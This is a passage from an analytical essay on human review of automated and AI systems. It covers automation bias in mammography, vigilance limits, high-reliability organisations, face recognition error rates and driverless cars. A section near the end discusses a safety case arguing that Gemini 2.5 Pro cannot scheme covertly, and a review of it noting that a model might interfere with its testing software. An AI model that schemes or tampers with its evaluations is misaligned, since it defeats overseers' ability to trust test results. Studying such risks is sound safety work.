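*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared how professionals read mammograms with and without a CAD tool's output. The researchers chose 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer, so that the tool had failed on 20 of the 30 cancer cases. Twenty professional readers saw the films with the tool's output. When these readers did unexpectedly badly, the researchers had 19 others read the same films without it.

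| Share of cancers that readers recalled for tests | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Tool marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Tool marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Tool marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

On the films that the tool had left blank, readers with the tool missed 79% of the cancers, and readers without it missed 54%. This difference of 25 percentage points is close to the 30 points in the invented laboratory example. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader may search a blank film less thoroughly, or may notice something ambiguous and take the absence of a mark as reassurance. The tool also marked most healthy films, with about two marks per case, so a blank film was stronger evidence of health than a marked film was of cancer, which encouraged both behaviours.

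The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so those with the tool may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, though neither difference was statistically significant. Greater reluctance would explain part of the gap, but probably not why it was widest where the tool had marked nothing. Six of the cancers were probably undetectable, and leaving them out reduced the overall gap from 16 points to 12.

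An average can hide such effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without the same tool. The original trial had found no significant average effect. In the new analysis, the tool raised the detection rate of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers. It lowered the detection rate of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on the 15 most difficult cancers, or about two cancers per reader. The analysis was exploratory, and the
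second result rests on only six readers. If the effect is real, the tool did the most harm to the readers a hospital would rely on for its hardest cases.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

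### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better automation can make the remaining human work harder. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. But designers' own errors cause many operating problems, and designers leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Typically the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which requires attention and skills that the operator has little chance to exercise while the automation is working.

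Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's experiments that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. Twelve times every half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to report it. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. They still caught more than 70%, but they had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, while someone who supervises a reliable system may wait months for one.

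A reviewer has an advantage over a supervisor because each item requires a decision, but rare errors are still easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. If reviewers behaved the same way, reducing a component's error rate fiftyfold, from 50% of items to 1%, would reduce the errors that get past review only about twelvefold, from 3.5% of items to 0.3%.

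Reviewers' skills can also decline. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel, looking only at examinations that doctors carried out without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The comparison was observational, so a change in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

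An organisation may not notice that it is losing a skill it will need. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* represents the problem with a formula for the chance of missing an error:

P(miss) = Φ(a − b√I)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a depends on how many false alarms the organisation allows, and b is the size of the error. I is the total precision of the evidence from the person, the automated checker and some baseline information. This example uses a false-alarm rate of 5%, b = 1, and invented contributions to I of 4 from the person, 11 from the checker and 1 from the baseline. While the checker works, the pair misses 0.9% of errors, and would miss 3.4% if the person had no skill. If the checker breaks down, a skilled person misses 28% and an unskilled one 74%. A manager who judges the person's skill only in normal operation, where it reduces the miss rate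 by 2.5 percentage points, would therefore underestimate its value during a breakdown, where it reduces the rate by 46 points.

### A mistaken picture of the situation

Attention and skill do not help a person who has misunderstood what is happening. The Kegworth pilots, for example, shut down the healthy right engine. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-400*, the vibration stopped as soon as they reduced power on that engine. *British Midland B737-400 at Kegworth* explains that the damaged left engine happened to settle at that moment, which seemed to confirm that the right engine was at fault. The vibration returned on the final approach, when the left engine lost power and the plane could no longer reach the runway.

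The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400* (1990) found that the combination of heavy vibration, noise, shuddering and a smell of fire was outside the pilots' training and experience. Both pilots acted on the same mistaken diagnosis, so the second provided little independent protection. Passengers and cabin crew could tell that the trouble was on the left.

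Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an AI assistant that only explained its own reasoning would not have been enough at Kegworth. It would have had to work out that the pilots believed the wrong engine was damaged and direct their attention to the instruments that contradicted them. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect people and AI to be poor judges of each other's behaviour, because they build different models of the world.

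A reviewer and a tool that work from the same information can also falsely confirm each other's conclusions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI system as each seeing some of the available cues. If each sees 10 equally informative cues and 8 of them are the same, they have 12 different cues between them. A reviewer who treats the system's agreement as an independent opinion counts 20 cues and becomes far too confident. This error, which economists call correlation neglect, is a particular risk when a reviewer reads only the system's summary of a case.

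### What happens on average

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Radpour cites this meta-analysis in support of adding AI as a further layer, and the first figure supports that. The second means that adding a person can worsen a system that already works better than people do.

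Combinations of people and AI did worst on decisions, scoring 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner alone. When creating content, such as text or images, they scored 0.19 above it, but that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero and came from only about a tenth of the results. Results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination scored 0.46 above them. In one bird-identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below it. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task also know when to disregard advice about it.

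Later experiments had mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for written diagnostic cases. The doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without access. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on half of their cases scored 73%, and those whose advice contained no planted errors scored 85%. However, Radpour cites clinical research from 2025 in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

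Models have improved a great deal since most of this research was done. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, adding a person will lower average accuracy on a growing number of decisions. That would not settle whether a safety-critical system should have a reviewer, because most of these experiments measured average accuracy on tasks where errors were common. A reviewer who overrules many correct outputs could still be worthwhile if they catch a few errors that would kill someone. But an organisation that justifies its reviewers this way needs evidence that they catch such errors.

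### How to make review more effective

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have people make a judgement before they see the tool's output. Telling them to do so is not enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment were told to look at the films first, and apparently the tool still influenced them. Software can enforce the order by recording the first judgement before it shows the output. In laboratory searches for simulated tumours, volunteers missed fewer when they had to search before the tool's marks appeared, with no increase in false alarms. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion, for example by deciding first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked those designs least.

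Recording the first judgement also shows how often people fail without help and on which cases. An engineer needs this information to estimate the covariance. However, the tool then saves no labour, because somebody still reads every case in full.

Warnings about a tool's possible errors can reduce over-reliance on it if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance.

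Routing sends each case to the person or algorithm likely to handle it best. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) estimates the probability that the doctors and the algorithm will err on each case. For the doctors, the estimate is the share who disagreed with an agreed final grade. The algorithm's probability is harder to estimate because neural networks' confidence scores are often misleading, which also limits abstention. Even rough routing can be useful. In the laboratory example, a second person who checked only the hard half would cut the misses from 20% to 8%, for half the extra work of a full second check. This works only if someone can identify the hard cases beforehand.

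Seeded test cases are known errors that an organisation hides among a reviewer's ordinary work. For example, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Seeding makes errors less rare for the reviewer and lets the organisation measure how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 90 of 100 planted errors probably has a true detection rate between 82% and 95%. The planted errors must resemble the component's real errors, or the measured rate will not apply to the real ones.

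Such a measurement is better than a general figure, such as the HSE's assumption that an operator fails on 1 demand in 10. Engineers have formal methods for estimating human error, such as the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). But Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that scarce data and dependence on expert judgement still limit the field.

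None of these measures works if reviewers have too little time. A reviewer who needs two minutes per item can check 180 in six hours. If the system produces 1,000 items a day, the same reviewer has about 22 seconds for each. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar and growing mismatch in software development, where AI can produce work faster than people can review it. The organisation can hire more reviewers, automate part of the check or reduce the output. If it does none of these, it should not assume that reviewers will achieve the detection rate measured at two minutes per item.

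### What Article 14 asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk and the circumstances. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

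A reviewer with enough time and authority can disregard an output or press a stop button, but noticing anomalies is much harder. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, the tool failed on two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in an earlier trial in which all the readers had used it. Ten of the 20 readers later answered a questionnaire. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial. The readers were trained professionals, but they could not see the tool's misses because nobody told them which patients had cancer.

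Reviewers can also be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Tan, found that the bias affects novices and experts alike and that training alone does not prevent it. A provider could train every reviewer and still have reviewers who miss most of the system's errors. Article 14 sets no detection rate that would expose this. Reviewers can realistically do what the Article describes only if the organisation supplies the missing information by planting errors and following up on real outcomes.

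The Article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification is a sound requirement, but two people who compare the same blurred images may accept the same false match. Like the two researchers in the laboratory example, they will usually add less reliability than their individual error rates suggest.

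### Why review is not enough as a general rule

Tan argues that human review of every AI contribution is a cautious response but "not a complete organizing principle" for assurance. Such review does not in itself record what someone checked, against which requirement, or what should happen when the evidence is insufficient. Tan wants engineers to decide these things separately for each unit of work. A program should check any property it can check reliably. Engineers can set a statistical threshold for acceptance where similar cases recur and trusted answers exist. Some units should keep their established software or involve no AI. Engineers should use human judgement where it is the appropriate way to accept a result, including where competent experts may legitimately disagree.

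Tan applied the scheme to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that generated the part's geometry, and conventional software admitted it after it passed 23 checks. Some of the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. Under rules fixed before the run, those results could not pass automatically, so they went to an engineer for judgement. Tan ran this single case personally and does not claim it shows that the structure is safe or that the workflow is dependable. The case also did not measure the error rate of the engineer's judgement on those stresses.

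## What is required of the organisation that uses the system

Reviewers need enough time for each item, feedback on what they missed and managers who support them when they stop something. Only their organisation can provide these. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that AI should be used in high-risk work only if the people and the software together function as a high-reliability organisation, because powerful technology magnifies both design errors and human failures.

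The concept began partly as an answer to Perrow, who concluded after the accident at Three Mile Island that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that seemed to avoid them, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld summarised the findings as five attributes. Dietterich lists these and proposes, in much the same order, properties that would give an AI system something similar:

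| Attribute | What the organisation does | What Dietterich wants from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Assumes that unseen ways of failing exist, studies near misses, and treats a quiet period as a sign of poor vigilance | Constant checks of its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies, near misses and side effects |
| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | Employs people with varied expertise, rotates jobs and holds adversarial reviews | Several diverse models, and methods that limit the damage when a model is wrong |
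| Sensitivity to operations | Keeps a small group who always know what is going on and ask whether known inputs explain it | A good interface, a structure people can understand and behaviour they can predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practises improvising solutions to new problems | Planning with people in real time, instead of following a fixed policy |
| Under-specification of structures | Lets experts decide, lets anyone halt operations, and spreads reports of anomalies widely | Estimates of its own expertise and each operator's, so that problems go to the right person |

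Some of these properties have exact definitions. In the slides for a talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich measures an anomaly by how improbable the system's own forecast had made it:

anomaly score = −log P(new observation | previous observation and action)

With natural logarithms, an observation with a predicted probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2. To find a near miss, the system changes an earlier situation or action slightly and recalculates what would have followed. For example, a car that passed a cyclist safely had a near miss if it would have hit her had it braked a fifth of a second later. This calculation needs a model of cause and effect, and Dietterich describes the problem as under-studied.

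The slides also grade the state of the art at the time, probably around 2018. Autonomous systems got an A for keeping track of their situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. Teams of people and AI got two Cs and two Ds. Today's language models can at least propose explanations and workarounds, so the low grades may be out of date, but a proposed workaround still needs checking before anyone relies on it.

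Dietterich draws three lessons from the research. Developers should build combined systems of people and software that have the five attributes. Nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. The AI system should monitor the people for signs of trouble, such as complacency or hubris, and have the power to halt operations.

### The Vincennes and the Aegis system

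Dietterich came to the subject through *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, and particularly its account of the Vincennes accident. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, a US cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised defence system, Aegis, could track aircraft and fire missiles automatically, but the captain gave the order to fire.

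The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data from Aegis and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the official inquiry found that they were under severe stress, according to the newspaper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The inquiry also faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. The editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that the crew of at least one other US ship nearby interpreted the same information correctly.

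The people therefore acted on wrong information even though the equipment, like the instruments at Kegworth, had the correct information. Better radar would not have helped much, so the remedy had to involve training and procedures. *Iran Air Incident*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that government auditors at the time complained that operational tests of Aegis had left out training for stress. According to Scharre, whose account Dietterich repeats in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the Navy then completely overhauled how it trained Aegis crews and adopted many practices of high-reliability organisations.

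The accident supports Dietterich's claim that the organisation matters, but it is weak evidence that these practices solve the problem. Crews rarely face such a decision, so a long period without an accident proves little. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea.

The comparison with machine learning is also limited because Aegis and the Patriot air-defence system follow fixed rules. Engineers can therefore, in principle, trace why a given input produced a given output (ARI, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). After an accident, they can often establish what the software did and change the training accordingly, which is much harder with a neural network.

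Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that research on military accidents has paid too little attention to how software is bought and written. Contractors often develop it with little input from the people who will use it. A police force or hospital that buys a trained model is in a similar position because, however well it is run, it can only work around faults that the supplier built in.

### Can any organisation be reliable enough?

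Perrow's normal accident theory implies that some systems will have accidents however well an organisation runs them. In a complex, tightly coupled system, people have neither the time nor the understanding to stop a small fault from spreading. Extra safeguards make the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. If this is right, Dietterich's condition may be impossible to meet for the systems that need it most.

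The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the idea on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, where there is strong reason to be careful, and found previously unknown near-accidents. His conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons for them: redundant safety devices often fail together from a hidden common cause, failures spread quickly, and people protecting narrow interests don't learn fully from accidents. His book *The limits of safety* concludes that backup systems, discipline and learning by trial and error have not made the arsenal safe.

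The same near-accidents can also support the opposite conclusion. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a reader may take them as proof of either luck or robust defences, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, compares it to a turkey's experience before Thanksgiving. After 81 years without an accidental detonation, Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who begins in complete ignorance, would give only an even chance of another 81.

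Leveson and colleagues also doubt Perrow's theory itself. His chart of industries puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents and mining fairly low, but airliners rarely crash and mining has always been dangerous. They argue that he should have looked at particular designs instead of classifying whole industries. For example, air traffic control is safe largely because engineers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Hopkins (2014) goes further in *Issues in safety science* and says that normal accident theory fails to explain any real accident.

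This helps Dietterich's case, because designers can reduce the complexity that Perrow treated as given. But Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the research on high-reliability organisations.

### Do the five attributes cause the good record?

The organisations in the original studies had advantages that most others lack. The researchers reported that these organisations understood their technology almost completely and had stable technical processes. The flight deck of an aircraft carrier, for example, had changed slowly over decades. The researchers also studied carriers in peacetime, when crews could postpone flights in bad weather and safe landings were the main purpose of the exercise.

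Machine learning has none of these advantages. Nobody comes close to fully understanding how a large neural network works, and each retraining changes it. Most organisations that use machine learning also exist for a purpose other than safety, so deadlines and costs compete with safety. Leveson and colleagues give the example of NASA. Its managers said that safety came first, but before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the agency gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

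They also object that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although its legs, engines and software all worked as specified. The legs produced a normal burst of electrical noise as they unfolded, and the software registered it as a landing and shut down the engines. An organisation can have the same kind of accident even if everybody does their own task reliably.

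The attributes of high-reliability organisations can even cause harm. These organisations let anyone raise an alarm and send reports of anomalies well beyond a fixed chain. At Kenwood High School, that combination ended with police drawing their guns on a student. Leveson and colleagues explain that such freedom works on an aircraft carrier because the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing but not order one, and stopping a landing almost always leaves the aircraft safe. It is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Calling the police to a school is riskier still, so it should not have been a decision that anyone could make.

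It is also hard to know whether the attributes produced the good records. The researchers chose organisations because they had few accidents and then described what they found. Suppose that 100 equally mediocre organisations each have a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year. After 20 years, about 67 of them will have had none. A researcher who visited only those 67 might credit their shared habits for what was luck. To test whether the habits mattered, the researcher would have to look for them in the other 33 as well. Hopkins says it has proved impossible even to identify real high-reliability organisations on which to test or refine the theory.

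Medicine has tried many of the practices. According to Dietterich's slides, the research influenced the patient safety movement, which introduced checklists in operating rooms and let any member of a surgical team stop an operation. *Safety III*, a paper that presents Leveson's approach as an alternative, reports that progress in preventing harm to patients since 1999 has been limited outside a few areas. This does not show that the practices failed, because nobody knows how many patients would have been harmed without them.

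Defenders of the research can reasonably reply that they never promised perfection. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) claims only that organisations can sometimes maintain strong safety with unreliable components, if they actively manage the known limitations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that both theories can be true of one organisation at different times. Good practices keep small failures under control for years, then gradually erode until an unlikely event causes the kind of accident Perrow described.

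Organisations find it hard to notice a gradual decline in their own safety practices. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. It concludes that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still have a catastrophe. However, three disasters cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid disaster, a weakness the paper's method shares with research on high-reliability organisations.

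On this evidence, the five attributes are worth working on, but having them does not show that an organisation is safe. Dietterich's warning against deployment holds against most of the objections because it requires less proof. One only has to show that the people in a particular situation could not catch and correct the system's errors.

### Giving a machine the power to halt people

Dietterich's proposal that AI systems should monitor the people around them is the most speculative of his lessons. He expects software to become able to detect problems such as over-confidence, inertia and "bullheadedness" in a team. In the AIhub version, he argues that any human member of a high-reliability organisation can halt operations, so the AI system should be able to as well. In his slides, he specifies that the system should abort the mission and switch to a safe backup plan if teamwork is breaking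 down.

Some cars already do a simple version of this by checking whether the driver is watching the road. But it is much easier to monitor where a driver is looking than to monitor a team for hubris. A monitor for rare breakdowns will also raise mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Suppose a control room works 1,000 shifts a year and its teamwork fails dangerously in 10 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of the bad shifts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will halt work correctly 9 times and wrongly about 50 times, and staff would soon look for a way to switch it off.

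A wrongful halt is also harmless only where stopping is safe. A surgical team, unlike an assembly line, cannot simply stop in the middle of an operation. The monitor would itself be a learned component, so it would need its own evidence of reliability. For the same reason, somebody would have to be able to overrule it, and an over-confident team is likely to do so.

Giving the monitor a weaker power would avoid much of this difficulty. When it detects a problem, it could call in a second team or require another person to confirm the next irreversible action. Its mistakes would then cause delays of minutes, so the organisation could tolerate more of them. The monitor would keep the power to halt for situations that have a safe state, as on the flight deck.

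### What 91.3% false alerts meant in South Wales

Dietterich illustrates the warning against deployment with live face recognition, in which police cameras are used to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. South Wales Police published results for 15 deployments at public events. The software correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alerts, so 91.3% of the 2,685 alerts were false.

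Dietterich calls this "a false alarm rate of 91.3%", which is easy to misunderstand. It doesn't mean that the software wrongly flagged 91.3% of the people who walked past. Two different rates are involved:

share of alerts that are false = false alerts / all alerts

false-alert rate per face = false alerts / faces scanned that are not on the list

If the cameras scanned 500,000 faces (an invented figure), the false-alert rate per face was about 0.5%. Nearly all the alerts were still false because hardly anyone in the crowd was wanted. With ten times as many wanted people in the same crowd, the same software would have produced about 2,340 correct alerts, and only 51% of all alerts would have been false. Police can use the share of false alerts to judge how much to trust an alert, but a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake is given by the rate per face. Neither figure measures how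 many wanted people passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

One event also skews the average. By the force's own figures, the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff produced 2,297 of the false alerts and 173 of the correct ones. At the other 14 events, about 72% of alerts were false.

Dietterich thought a police force could still use such a system reliably by having staff check every alert, look for patterns in the errors, and keep verifying the list of warrants and the source of the photographs. The AIhub version adds fallback methods to compensate for the software's known weaknesses, such as poorer performance on dark skin. Dietterich did not know what South Wales Police actually did, so he was judging what is possible.

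### The record since then

British police now report a far lower rate of false alerts. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.1 million faces in London, according to its annual report on the technology. The software raised 2,077 alerts, and police made 962 arrests. The force counted 10 of the alerts as false, which is 0.5%, compared with 91.3% in the early South Wales figures, and about one false alert per 310,000 faces scanned.

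Eight of those ten people were black. If half the faces scanned had belonged to black people, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time, and less often if the share were smaller. Ten cases are too few to measure the difference, but they are a reason to investigate it.

How officers treat people who are wrongly flagged matters even when the error rate is low. In February 2024 Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, near London Bridge after software produced a false alert. He showed them identity documents, but they kept him for up to half an hour and asked for his fingerprints. The officers gave the alert more weight than the evidence in front of them.

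The most serious known harm has come from a different use, in which police search a database of photographs for a face from a crime scene. The larger the database, the more wrong matches the search produces. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will return about 10 wrong people, even if the culprit is not in the database.

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people based on facial recognition matches without independent evidence against them. It identified at least eight wrongful arrests. In most of those cases, police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi or comparing fingerprints.

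Some of the checks that police did carry out were not independent. In Detroit, software matched a blurred image of a shoplifter to Robert Williams, and police put his photograph in a line-up. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out, and police arrested him in January 2020. The software had chosen Williams because his face resembled the blurred image, so the contractor, relying on the same poor image, was likely to pick him whether or not he was guilty. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

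Dietterich opposed face recognition on body-worn police cameras. A lone officer confronting someone believed to be armed has no colleague to check an alert and no time to question it. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on cameras made by Axon, with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers on patrol received no alerts during the trial, and specialists reviewed the matches afterwards.

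That precaution makes the trial much safer, but it also leaves Dietterich's objection unanswered. The trial can show how accurate the software is on a moving officer's camera, but not what an officer would do with a false alert. Suppose 1,000 officers each pass 300 people a day. At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, together they would get about one false alert a day. At one error per 6,000 faces, they would get 50, and a few of those might come during a confrontation.

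### The five questions for live face recognition

1. **Required failure rate.** The Metropolitan Police has aimed for no more than one false alert per 1,000 faces. For 3.1 million faces that would allow 3,100 false alerts, more than all the alerts that the software raised in the year. A requirement for the whole system would instead limit wrongful stops and arrests, for each ethnic group as well as overall. No British law sets such a limit.
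2. **Evidence.** The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the London and South Wales forces and published its results in 2023. At one setting the software recognised 89% of the people on the list. It raised one false alert per 6,000 faces with a list of 10,000 people, and one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000, so a longer list needs new evidence. The ten false alerts in London support a claim of fewer than about one per 180,000 faces at 95% confidence, provided that police recognised every false alert and that conditions stay the same.
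3. **What catches the errors.** An officer compares the two faces and then speaks to the person. When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, it accepted that human review was an important safeguard but noted that people also make mistakes, particularly in identification. A passer-by who closely resembles a wanted person may mislead both the software and the officer. A document or fingerprint is a more independent check than a second look at the same image.
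4. **Whether the person can do the job.** A team beside a camera van can compare the images, and can let somebody go if in doubt. They have little time before the person walks on, and the Thompson case shows that they may continue to believe an alert. An officer acting alone in a confrontation could not realistically do this job.
5. **Whether the organisation learns.** False alerts come to light when officers establish who somebody is, and the London force publishes its totals. Missed people leave no trace unless the force sends volunteers past the cameras, as the laboratory did. The 2020 judgment also found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. A force can learn little about errors it has not looked for.

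These answers support limited use of live face recognition by a trained team with a short watchlist, strict rules for identity checks and published results, but they do not support sending alerts to lone officers.

### Evidence about the organisation in a safety case

Developers of AI models have also begun to write assurance cases, usually called safety cases. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that such harm would require the model to be aware of its own situation and to have the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that the model had failed tests of both abilities.

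*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and making its reasoning explicit, but judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim about real use. For example, nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file.

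The reviewers also objected that the case relied on tests of the product alone. Established safety-critical industries also require evidence about how an organisation develops its product and manages safety. Barrett and colleagues describe four ways in which a case without such evidence can fail:

- The developer updates the model after the tests, and nobody checks whether the results still apply.
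- The testing software is faulty, or the model interferes with it.
- Commercial pressure leads managers to weaken oversight, and nobody has the authority to stop them.
- The staff who produce the evidence lack the necessary skills, or work where people do not report mistakes.

Two accidents with ordinary software show how much depends on an organisation's controls. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In each case, a single change passed through the organisation's normal controls without the help of a stealthy or intelligent adversary. This undermines DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm.

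The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. The company may also have unpublished evidence about its organisation. Bloomfield helped to develop the method that the reviewers applied and had already argued that assurance should cover whole systems, so the review does not come from outside that school of thought.

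Even so, the review makes Dietterich's requirement easier to apply. An outsider can check whether a company repeats its tests after every update, who may veto a release and whether anyone has ever used that veto, but cannot measure whether the company is preoccupied with failure. A police force can likewise show how many alerts its officers rejected, what they checked before each arrest and what changed after the last mistake.

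## Driverless cars and supervised driver assistance

Carmakers combine people and driving software in two main ways. In a driverless taxi, the software does all the driving within stated operating conditions, and office staff help when it sends them a question. In a car with supervised driver assistance, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The engineering body SAE International calls these Level 4 and Level 2 automation. The owner is a human supervisor, while the office staff are closer to the fallback for a model that abstains, because a case reaches them only if the software passes it on.

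### One closed lane in each design

Suppose road workers have closed a freeway lane with cones, and a car approaches in that lane at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second). The cones come into view 200 metres ahead, just under seven seconds away.

The driverless car's response depends on how its software interprets the cones. If the software recognises a closure, the car changes lanes. If the software is uncertain, the car can slow down or stop and send a request to a remote worker, who looks at the camera views and answers. The worker has as long as the car can safely wait, which may be minutes on a quiet street but much less in a freeway lane. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, describes remote assistance as a way for its software to get more information from a person in challenging or uncommon situations. Such assistance does little about confident mistakes,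 because if the software wrongly treats the lane as open, it sends no request and the worker cannot help.

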